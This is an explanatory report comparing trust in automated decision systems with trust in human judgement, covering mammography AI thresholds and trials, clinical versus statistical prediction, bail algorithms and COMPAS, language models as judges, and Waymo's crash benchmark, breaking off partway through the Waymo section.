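# Trust in deep learning and in human judgement for high-stakes decisions

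## What is being compared, and what trust in a decision-maker means

Hospitals, courts, welfare offices and election authorities now use computers for decisions that people used to make: whether a scan shows cancer, whether a defendant is likely to offend again, whether a family owes money back, how many votes a candidate has won. Someone can lose their health, liberty, income or vote because of a mistake in these decisions. The question is whether, and under what conditions, an automated system deserves the trust that people give to human judgement in such cases. Deep learning, the technique behind most current artificial intelligence, has made the question more pressing. Engineers fit a many-layered neural network to examples, so its behaviour comes from learned numbers rather than rules someone wrote. But the question is older than deep learning, and much of the evidence on it comes from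 ordinary software.

### How a neural network reaches a decision

Breast screening is one example. A mammogram is a set of four X-ray images, two of each breast, and a reader has to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Changes in cancer detection and false-positive recall in mammography using artificial intelligence* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a network built for this task by Lunit, a South Korean company that also funded the study. The developers collected 170,230 mammograms from five institutions in South Korea, the United States and Britain. Of these, 36,468 were labelled as cancer, confirmed by biopsy, 59,544 as benign changes, and 74,218 as normal, confirmed by at least a year of follow-up. The developers trained the network on most of them.

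LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of the field, set out how training works. A computer passes the numbers that make up an image through successive layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. In symbols, its output is max(0, Σ wᵢxᵢ), where the x's are the incoming numbers and the w's are the weights. The last layer produces a score. Before training the score is worthless. An error function E measures how far it lies from the correct label, and for each weight the algorithm computes ∂E/∂w, the rate at which the error would rise if that weight grew slightly. It then moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction:

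w (new) = w (old) − η · ∂E/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. The algorithm repeats this over many small batches of examples until the average error stops falling. Engineers then measure performance on a test set, a collection of examples that played no part in the training.

A deep network learns what each layer should respond to, without an engineer specifying it. In image networks, the first layer typically learns to respond to edges, the next to simple arrangements of edges, and later ones to larger shapes. Older software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms used descriptions of tumours that people had designed, and Kim and colleagues attribute much of deep learning's advantage to replacing those descriptions with learned ones. But because the descriptions are learned, nobody can inspect the network and find a readable definition of the cancer it detects.

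Lunit's network gives every point in an image a score between 0 and 1, and the highest score anywhere in a mammogram's four images becomes the score for the mammogram. To turn that score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold at which the woman is called back. The developers chose 0.1 because the network caught 90% of the cancers in a set of tuning scans at that threshold, so a score of 0.1 does not mean a one-in-ten chance of cancer. Cancers also made up 21% of the scans in the development data but less than 1% in ordinary screening, so scores learned from that data cannot simply be read as probabilities of cancer in screening.

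### What moving the threshold does

At any threshold, sensitivity is the share of cancers that the system flags, and specificity is the share of cancer-free cases that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) tested a later version of the Lunit product, which gives scores from 0 to 100, on 1,200 breasts, 318 of them with cancer. The images came from the test cases that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) uses to check its own readers.

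| Reader | Cancers missed (of 318) | False alarms (of 882) |
|---|---|---|
| Network, threshold 10 (the developer's choice) | 36 | 111 |
| Network, threshold 4.5 | 25 | about 184 |
| Average human reader | 40 | 184 |

The first two rows use the same network weights with different thresholds. With the threshold moved, the network found 11 more cancers and raised about 73 more false alarms. Human readers also use a threshold. They grade each breast from 1 to 5 and recall the woman at 3 or above. The comparison doesn't obviously favour either side, but the conditions differed from ordinary screening. The organisers had picked difficult cases, more than a quarter of the breasts contained cancer, and neither the readers nor the network could see a woman's earlier scans. Lunit funded this study too, but had no part in producing it.

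The area under the curve, or AUC, is a common summary measure that does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. In the NHS test, the network reached 0.942 and the human readers averaged 0.878. A system with a high AUC ranks cases well, but its threshold may still be set at a level that serves patients badly.

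Choosing a threshold involves judging how bad each kind of error is, even when a formula sets the threshold. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, considered using a network called Mirai to remove low-risk mammograms from radiologists' workload. They scored 114,229 past mammograms, of which 864 came from women with cancer. With the threshold at 0.05, radiologists would not have read 49 of the mammograms from women with cancer, and would still have had to read 72,287 cancer-free ones. At 0.20, they would not have read 223 of the mammograms from women with cancer, and would have had to read 28,368 cancer-free ones.

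A standard formula, Youden's J, selects the higher threshold, which the paper calls "mathematically optimal", though it recommends neither threshold. The formula maximises sensitivity + specificity − 1, so it gives equal weight to a percentage point of each. In this population, a point of sensitivity amounts to about nine cancers and a point of specificity to about 1,134 healthy scans. In effect, using the formula means accepting one more missed cancer for every 131 cancer-free scans that radiologists need not read. Some hospitals might defend that exchange, but they would have to do so on grounds of health and cost, because the formula only applies a rate that somebody has already accepted.

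A threshold may also work less well on some machines than on others. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) applied a single cutoff of 23 to scans from several manufacturers' machines. The algorithm flagged 23.5% of the scans from Siemens machines and only 5.0% of those from Philips machines. Of 115 cancers that doctors had found at screening, 16 fell below the cutoff, 12 of them on Philips scans.

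### Deciding alone and giving advice

In the arrangement that Bernstein and colleagues studied, the network alone decides which scans to rule out, and no radiologist looks at those scans. Its decisions should therefore be compared with what radiologists would have done with the same scans. Radiologists had missed 82 of the 223 cancers that fell below the higher threshold, so the network would have missed 141 that they caught. Counting all 223 would have overstated the loss from using the network.

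Other systems advise a person, who makes the decision. Kim and colleagues asked 14 radiologists to judge 320 mammograms, first unaided and then with the network's output. The radiologists' AUC rose from 0.810 to 0.881, but the network alone scored 0.940, so they evidently did not take all of its advice. The accuracy of a person working with a system cannot be worked out from the accuracy of either alone. Readers can also err the other way by accepting a wrong output despite contrary evidence, a tendency known as automation bias. Whether a system advises or decides alone, the result counts as an automated decision, because the system's output affects what happens to the patient.

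### Software that follows written rules

In rule-based software, by contrast, people write the steps and can specify beforehand what those steps should achieve. A program that counts votes has a specification that defines how each valid ballot changes the totals. An inspector can compare the code with the specification, or feed in ballots whose correct result she already knows, and any departure is a fault in a particular part of the program. This was true even of the electronic voting machines that Ireland bought and never used nationwide.

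Nobody can write such a specification for how a tumour appears in an array of pixels, which is why the network needs training examples. Checks on the network are therefore statistical and depend on the quality of the labels. The 25 cancers it missed at the lower threshold were not caused by a faulty line of code that someone could correct, and a network that works exactly as its makers intended will still miss some.

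Much of the public record of harm concerns rule-based software. In many of these cases, people relied on an output they could not easily check and stood by it when other evidence contradicted it. These problems can arise whether people wrote a program's steps or the program learned them from data, and they arose even where there was a specification to test the software against. However, the cases cannot show that neural networks are inaccurate. Learned systems can also make errors on cases unlike their training examples, and inspecting the code will not reveal these errors.

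### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever one feels about it. Trust is the attitude of depending on someone or something without checking each time. Either can occur without the other. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automatic equipment, Lee and See mention operators who trust a device but have no time to engage it. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier gives an example of reliance without trust. People who learn that someone has poisoned food at the local shop may have no choice but to keep buying there.

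For Baier, trust differs from reliance because it depends on another person's good will. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Trusting someone means leaving them an opportunity to do harm, confident that they will not take it. Baier treats trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has some discretion over how to look after it. That discretion has limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well. In her later lectures, *Trust*, Baier includes belief in the other person's competence as well as their good will, and any account of trust that covers doctors needs both.

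A neural network is ordinarily thought to bear no one good or ill will. If so, Baier's account implies that people can rely on a network but cannot, strictly speaking, trust it, and that any trust is placed in the people who built it, bought it and set its threshold. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) notes that philosophers still dispute whether AI can be a proper object of trust, and uses the word more broadly to mean reliance on AI under vulnerability, uncertainty and limited control. The broader sense is useful in practice because a woman whose scan no radiologist will read depends on the network much as she would have depended on the radiologist, and she needs to know whether that dependence is sound. Baier's analysis still helps identify what to ask about that dependence, including what she has entrusted, how much discretion goes with it, and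 who granted that discretion.

Trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify trust. In people, psychologists usually name ability, integrity and benevolence. For automation, Lee and See name three counterparts: performance (what the system does and has done), process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers made it for). A network with an excellent record on screening mammograms may therefore be untrustworthy on another kind of scan.

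More trust is therefore not always better. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and link it to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Trust that falls short of a system's capabilities is distrust, which leads to disuse. Operators in paper mills, for instance, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Trust should match a system's reliability under specific conditions as well as on average. If a hospital applies one cutoff to scans from two makers' machines, and the results are as uneven as those above, it has reason to trust the output from one machine less than that from the other.

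Figures on how many people use or accept a system do not show whether they are right to do so. Irlenbusch argues that one has to compare people's behaviour with evidence of how trustworthy the system is. He adds that people who refuse a system are not always misjudging its accuracy, since some object to automated decisions on grounds of dignity or agency.

### What justifies trust in a human decision-maker

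Most patients know nothing about the person who reads their scan, but their trust can still be reasonable because the reader has a record of being right, the reader's errors are discovered, and someone is held responsible for them. This report reviews the evidence on automated systems for each of these in turn.

Breast screening has unusually good records of human accuracy. Taib and colleagues report that NHS readers must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year and regularly take a test of 60 difficult cases with known outcomes. Few judges or benefits officials face any similar test. Screening readers are still far from perfect, as the 40 cancers that the average reader missed show, and a fair comparison sets a machine against people's actual performance. Comparisons on past cases show whether a system matches human accuracy on those cases, while trials and records of systems in use show whether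 it does so in practice.

Errors in cancer screening come to light partly because a missed tumour grows and the patient returns. A false alarm usually leads to further tests that find nothing, and many programmes also have a second person read each scan. In other settings, an error may never be discovered. A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble if released, and a voter cannot tell from a printed total whether the machine counted her ballot. A flaw in software can also affect more people, since every hospital that runs the same network has the same weaknesses, whereas one radiologist's bad habits affect only that radiologist's patients. Technical tests of networks, the debate over whether people must understand a system to trust it, experiments on human reviewers and the audit of the Irish voting machines all concern the chance of finding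 errors before they do harm.

People can trust strangers in a professional role because those strangers are answerable for their work. Lee and See observe that the public trusts engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, whatever the ability of a particular engineer. A radiologist can lose a licence, face a claim for damages or have to explain a reading to a colleague. A deep learning model can't be held to account in any of these ways, so a company, a hospital or a public official has to answer for it. The law of accountability determines when one of them must do so, and case reports of failure show how often one has.

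## Comparing people and models on past cases

The simplest way to compare a person with a machine is to have both judge the same past cases, whose outcomes are on record, and count which was right more often. Psychologists and sociologists did this for decades before deep learning was in use. Most of their formulas were simple enough for a clerk to work out by hand, yet in most comparisons the formulas did at least as well as trained specialists.

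### Formulas against clinicians

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether specialists or statistical rules were better at making the predictions behind decisions such as whether to parole a prisoner or admit a depressed patient to hospital. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, explains that Meehl limited the question to cases where there is a short list of possible outcomes and the specialist and the rule have the same information. "Clinical" judgement means whatever goes on informally in the specialist's head, while a statistical rule is a fixed procedure based on how often each outcome followed in similar cases. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

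The earliest study he found dates from 1928. Ernest Burgess, a sociologist working with the parole board in Illinois, listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as his age, his type of offence and whether he had ever held a job, and gave him one point for each favourable fact. One of 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess then set a cutoff of ten points and compared his score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using a set of 1,000 men who had come before the board.

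| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

The score was slightly more accurate than the better psychiatrist when predicting success and equally accurate when predicting violation. But the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" when they liked, while the score covered everyone. The table also shows that all three were weak at predicting violation, which is the prediction that keeps people in prison. About half of the men the score marked as likely violators kept to their parole.

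Meehl found a dozen more studies for his book, and other researchers kept adding to them. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than people. Depending on how the researchers analysed the data, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and people in 6% to 16%. The advantage held regardless of the task or the judges' experience. A later review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, which Recht summarises, covered 48 predictions. Statistical methods did better in 52% of them and people in 10%, and the two were about level in the rest.

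People and formulas therefore often tie on accuracy, and the case for a formula then has to depend on something else, such as its cost or how easy it is to check. People do sometimes clearly outperform formulas, but this is uncommon.

### Why crude formulas do well

A linear model multiplies each fact about a case by a weight and adds up the results. Statisticians usually choose the weights that best fit past outcomes. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, examined models whose weights were chosen in other ways. He and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, put every variable on a common scale and made sure that each moved the prediction in the right direction, so that better school grades, for instance, always raised the predicted university grade. They then made all the weights equal or drew them at random. They also derived weights from human judges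 by fitting a model to each judge's predictions.

The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| What was predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
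| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights beat the average judge in all four tasks, and equal weights beat fitted ones in three. The last row is weaker evidence because Dawes could compare the admissions committee's ratings with later results for only 23 of the 111 students.

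Weights matter so little because changing them often leaves the ranking of cases much the same. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. Fitted weights also need 15 or 20 cases for every variable before they do better than equal weights, according to Dawes.

People still have to decide which facts to collect and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thinks they do this well but are bad at combining the facts. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula using the recorded features did predict survival. Kuncel (2013) cites later reviews that also found people effective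 at collecting information but less effective at combining it.

One reason is that people give the same facts different weights from one occasion to the next. Researchers call this unwanted variation noise. A 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg gives some idea of how much it reduces accuracy. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists looked at the scores of 861 psychiatric patients on a personality test and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's judgements, without using the true diagnoses. The model, which applied the same weights every time, was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on for 26 of the 29 psychologists.

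The average gain was small, from 0.28 to 0.31, and random weights reached 0.30. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from using sensible variables consistently, and the models probably did not capture special expertise that the psychologists were applying unevenly. In one study, the judges at first appeared to do better than the models. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and they classified 74% correctly, against 72% for the models of their judgements. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some skewed financial ratios, and 72% of the models then beat the officers they imitated. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

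None of these formulas predicted people's lives very well. A dean told Dawes that a formula with a correlation of 0.4 was no real improvement on a committee with 0.2, because "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation in outcomes and the committee for 4%, and that nobody had shown the rest to be predictable. These figures are a good reason to prefer the formula to the committee, but also a reason to hesitate before basing a severe decision on either.

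### How the scoring shapes the result

Recht argues that these results should surprise nobody, because the rules of the comparison favour statistics from the start. His argument uses some elementary decision theory. Suppose a forecaster must predict whether each of N people will reoffend. Let xᵢ be the recorded facts about person i, pᵢ the prediction, and yᵢ the outcome, which is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not. The organisers choose a scoring function S in advance and judge the forecaster by the average score:

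average score = (1/N) Σ S(pᵢ, yᵢ)

Under Meehl's conditions, two people with identical records must get the same prediction, because the forecaster has nothing else to go on. The organisers can therefore sort people into groups with the same record. If a share q of one group reoffends, the group's average score is

q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0)

and the best prediction p depends only on q and on the scoring function. A common choice of function is the Brier score, (p − y)², which works as a penalty, so lower is better. The best prediction is then exactly q, the group's rate of reoffending.

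If 30 of 100 people with the same record reoffend, a forecaster who gives each of them a 30% chance has an average penalty of 0.21. A clinician whose predictions swing between 10% and 50% with her mood will average 0.25, even though her average prediction is also 30%. The extra 0.04 comes from noise. Unless she is lucky, she can get below 0.21 only if she knows something about these people that the record leaves out.

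Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure determines the best procedure. His conclusion that statistical rules beat clinical intuition "almost by definition" goes somewhat too far, because the ideal rule in his proof uses rates that nobody knows until the outcomes are in. A real formula has to estimate those rates from earlier cases, and the estimates go wrong when there are too few cases or when the population changes. A specialist who had learned the same rates and applied them consistently would do as well as the formula. It therefore took the studies of Meehl, Dawes and Grove to establish whether real formulas beat real specialists. The proof does explain why a specialist cannot do better in such a comparison by treating each case as unique.

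Specialists often object that they notice exceptions. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will ignore the 90%. Meehl accepted that clinicians might have a talent for spotting such exceptions. But he wanted someone to count how often clinicians were right when they claimed a case was different, and to ignore those claims if they were less accurate than the table.

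Recht's deeper objection is that a doctor or trial judge may consider benefits to the individual that no scoring function includes, and that the person affected has little reason to care about the average. Choosing a score therefore involves the same kind of value judgement as choosing a threshold for mammograms. Someone has to decide which results count, and how much, before any comparison can show whether people or models do better.

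### Bail and the missing outcomes

Bail decisions fit Meehl's conditions unusually well. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and by law the decision depends on what the judge expects the defendant to do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on records of arrests in New York City to make that prediction. Their machine learning method combines many small decision trees, so the study is not evidence about deep neural networks.

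Comparing the algorithm with the judges was harder than training it. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that the data come from the judges' own earlier decisions, and nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem. It matters because judges see things that the case file omits. Suppose two young men have identical records, and a judge jails one of them because he made threats in the courtroom. The algorithm learns only from the other man, who was released and behaved well. It will then rate the jailed man as safe, and the data contain nothing to correct that rating.

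Outcomes are missing only for defendants whom a judge jailed. If the algorithm would jail someone whom a judge released, the outcome is on file. Kleinberg and colleagues used this, along with the fact that some judges are much more lenient than others. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest to jail. That leaves 80 people released, the same number as under the strict judge, and the researchers know how all 80 behaved. If they committed fewer crimes than the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose the extra ten to jail better than the strict judge did.

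The comparison is fair only if lenient and strict judges receive similar mixes of defendants. Lenient judges must also be about as good as strict ones at using what they see in the courtroom, since their choices determine who is in the starting group. These assumptions are easier to defend than assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same file.

Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities. They found similar results in national data. These are calculations about past cases, and no court released or jailed anyone because of them. They don't show what judges do when they see a score and are free to override it.

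Kleinberg and colleagues also repeated Goldberg's exercise on a much larger scale. They trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and it did better than the judges. They took this as a sign that judges treat noise as useful information. The judges had access to facts missing from the file, comparable to Professor Glotz's broken leg, and some of those facts must have been useful. On balance, though, the judges lost more through inconsistency than they gained from the extra facts.

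### The dispute over COMPAS

American courts already use commercial risk scores, the best known of which is COMPAS. According to *Psychological AI*, an article on designing algorithms around human psychology, courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants. It uses more than 130 variables, and its makers have not disclosed the formula. The article also repeats a finding that COMPAS predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

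In a 2018 study, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave paid online workers short descriptions of real defendants from Florida and asked who would reoffend. The workers' answers were about as accurate as the COMPAS scores for the same people. A formula that used only age and number of previous convictions also matched COMPAS. The formula's performance is not so surprising after Dawes's work, and it casts more doubt on the value of the other variables than on statistical prediction.

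In 2020 Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under the same conditions. In the original study, participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. When Lin's team removed this feedback, participants fell further behind the algorithms. Algorithms also did better when everyone received a fuller set of risk factors, and they beat people in the three other sets of cases the team examined.

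Both results can be correct, because they describe different tasks. Real courts are more like the conditions in which people did badly. A judge reads a long file and doesn't learn what became of the defendant before the next case, if ever. So the first experiment doesn't show that judges could do without statistical help, but it does show that a court has no reason to assume that a secret formula with 130 variables is better than a public one with two. *Psychological AI* describes one way to build a simpler formula for predicting who will miss a court date. The method selects a few variables, fits weights to them and then rounds the weights, which loses some precision but is meant to improve predictions on new cases.

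Researchers can check predictions of this kind only against later arrests or charges, which depend on where the police look as well as on who offends. Changing the formula does not remove this further limitation.

### When people and machines make different mistakes

Comparing two decision-makers by their average accuracy can hide how often they are wrong about the same cases, which is the most useful thing to know about them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond AI advice*, using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. These included possible skin cancers, colonoscopy images and predictions of rearrest. The AI systems were right 77% of the time across the datasets.

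Berger and colleagues used the recorded judgements to work out what would have happened under a simple rule. A person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this rule was 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate than the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises a person. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

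When the AI and the first person disagreed, a second person broke the tie. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but caught the error only 47% of the time when it was wrong. People tended to find the same cases hard, including many that the AI got wrong. The AI disagreed with the first person in 34 of every 100 cases and was right in 21 of them. On those averages, the tiebreaker would settle about 21 of the 34 disputes correctly, no more than the AI would have alone. The rule therefore improves on a person working alone and ensures that a person approves every decision, but in these data it adds little accuracy to a good AI system deciding alone. Results in individual datasets varied around these averages.

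### Language models and judges

Researchers have also begun to compare judges with large language models, which are deep networks trained on text. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, which other researchers had already used in an experiment on 31 American federal judges. The experimenters made the defendant either more or less sympathetic and the lower court's decision either consistent or inconsistent with precedent, in all four combinations.

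Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment showed a similar pattern. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern, responding to sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried several wordings of their instructions, but none made the model decide more like the judges. They call the model a "formalist" judge, meaning one who applies the rules and disregards other considerations.

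Their experiment measured what influences a decision, not its accuracy. A prediction that a released defendant will commit a crime can be checked later, but no later event will show who was right about an appeal. Anyone who thinks that sympathy has no place in such a case will prefer the model. Norton and Rapoport (2025), in *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, quote Posner and Saran on the opposite possibility, that a judge's willingness to depart from the rules is a strength and that GPT-4o is a worse judge because it lacks this willingness. A *Washington Post* columnist, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, likewise allowed that the result could reflect both the fallibility of judges and their wisdom.

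Judges who all give the same weight to a defendant's history are exercising discretion according to a policy, which others can debate and change. If the weight depends on which judge hears the appeal, the difference is noise, and two defendants with the same case get different results for no reason that either could accept. The war crimes experiment compared groups of judges, so its results do not show how much discretion and how much noise was present. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner returned to the subject. He described an experiment on choice of law, the rules that determine which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute, in which the judges had been inconsistent. He still thought that language models were unlikely to replace judges soon.

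GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently. Testing a stronger model would still not settle what a good decision is, because the experiment has no correct answer.

### Facts that the record omits

In all these comparisons, someone had already gathered the facts. Paar (2026) objects that this leaves out much of what judges do. They have to establish what happened, which takes social as well as legal skills, and justify the result to the people it affects. A trial judge who asks a hesitant witness another question may change the record that everyone else relies on. An experiment that starts from a finished file cannot measure that contribution.

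Medical comparisons have the same problem. Withholding earlier scans in the NHS mammogram test made the comparison even, but those scans might have helped one side more than the other.

People wouldn't necessarily beat models even if they could use everything they see. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse against formulas when the evidence included clinical interviews, where one might expect them to do best. Kleinberg's judges had seen the defendants in person, but a model that imitated them using only the case files still beat them. In both cases, the extra information seems to have come with extra noise.

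These findings are about averages, however, and a rare but decisive fact hardly affects an average. If one patient in a thousand has a condition that makes the standard treatment fatal, noticing it saves a life but raises a doctor's accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. Meehl's remedy would work here too. A hospital could ask its doctors to write down, before the outcome is known, each case in which they think the formula is wrong and why, and then check how often they were right. This would measure the skill that doctors most often claim over formulas and identify missing facts that the hospital could add to the record.

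## Trials and records of systems in use

A system that outperforms people on past cases may still perform worse than expected in use. People may ignore its advice or rely on it too heavily, and new cases may differ from those in the test. The selective labels problem also affects tests on past scans, as Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. If a program would have recalled a woman whom two radiologists did not recall, there is usually no biopsy to show whether the program was right.

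A randomised trial avoids much of this. Patients or staff are assigned the new system at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and researchers can follow what happens to everyone. A large difference in results must then come from the system and the way people used it. Without a trial, the next best evidence is a record of the system in use, compared with a record of people doing the same work.

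### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

The MASAI trial ran within Sweden's national screening programme and enrolled 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022. Half had the standard service, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, a commercial deep learning system first gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers.

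Finding more cancers is not enough to show that women benefit, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Detecting these tumours is called overdiagnosis, and women who have them removed go through unnecessary treatment. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Some are tumours that the readers missed, and others grew quickly after the scan. If the new arrangement finds dangerous tumours earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers. Deaths from breast cancer would be an even better measure, but counting them would take many more years.

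Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

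The trial was designed to test whether screening with AI was at most 20% worse than the standard service. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with the standard service, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is just under 1.20, so screening with AI passed the test. But the range also includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not prove the 12% reduction that AusDoc's headline treats as established.

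Sensitivity rose by more than chance would easily explain. The trial measured it as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise because screening misses fewer tumours or because it finds more harmless ones. The published rates imply that screening found nearly 80 more cancers in the AI group, which had about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light within two years without being found at screening. The next round of screening would have caught some of them, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others may be overdiagnosis, and two years of follow-up is too short to show which are which.

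The best-supported result is that, with this software, one radiologist can replace two for most mammograms while any rise in interval cancers stays below a fifth. The Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and the Swedish government funded the research.

The German study, known as PRAIM, is much larger but has a weaker design. Eisemann and colleagues followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use software from Vara, a Berlin company that employed some of the study's authors. The software tagged more than half of all scans as normal. If a radiologist judged a scan clear but the network scored it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to look again. The researchers put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists had used the software.

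The headline figures, which are statistically adjusted, are better for the AI group. Its radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 in the comparison group, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000, against 38.3. In the raw data, the detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0, and the AI group had the higher recall rate, at 44.5 against 38.4.

The researchers had good reason to adjust, because some radiologists used the new software for scans tagged "normal" in their worklist and then switched to their old software for the rest. This put more of the cancers in the comparison group. The team learned of the habit while the study was running and changed its analysis plan. It then ran several checks, including one with a pretend intervention that should have had no effect, and found no sign of remaining bias. The conclusions still depend on a model of how radiologists chose their software,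 whereas MASAI used random assignment.

Some of PRAIM's counts need no adjustment. The safety net showed 2,233 alerts to radiologists in the AI group, who changed their minds in 1,077 cases, and 204 of those women had cancer. A second reader might have spotted some of these cancers anyway. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans that the software had tagged as normal. When the study came out, nobody yet knew how many cancers there were among the cases where radiologists rejected the alert.

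Overdiagnosis is a concern here too. About 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct and may never do so. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance. Data on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, would help show whether the extra detections were overdiagnosis, but the study appeared before those results were available.

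### Waymo's crash record

Nobody has run a randomised trial of driverless cars. The main evidence is the crash record of Waymo, a ride-hailing company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo itself publishes the comparison with human drivers. Its cars depend heavily on deep learning, but the crash record also reflects other parts of the service, such as the sensors, the maps and the company's choice of where to drive.

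To build the human benchmark, analysts count the crashes that people have in the areas where Waymo operates and divide by an estimate of the miles they drive there. They use Waymo's benchmark for surface streets only, which leaves out motorways. They then multiply this crash rate by the distance Waymo's cars have driven with nobody at the wheel to get the number of crashes that average drivers would have had. The comparison counts every crash that a Waymo car was in, whoever was at fault.

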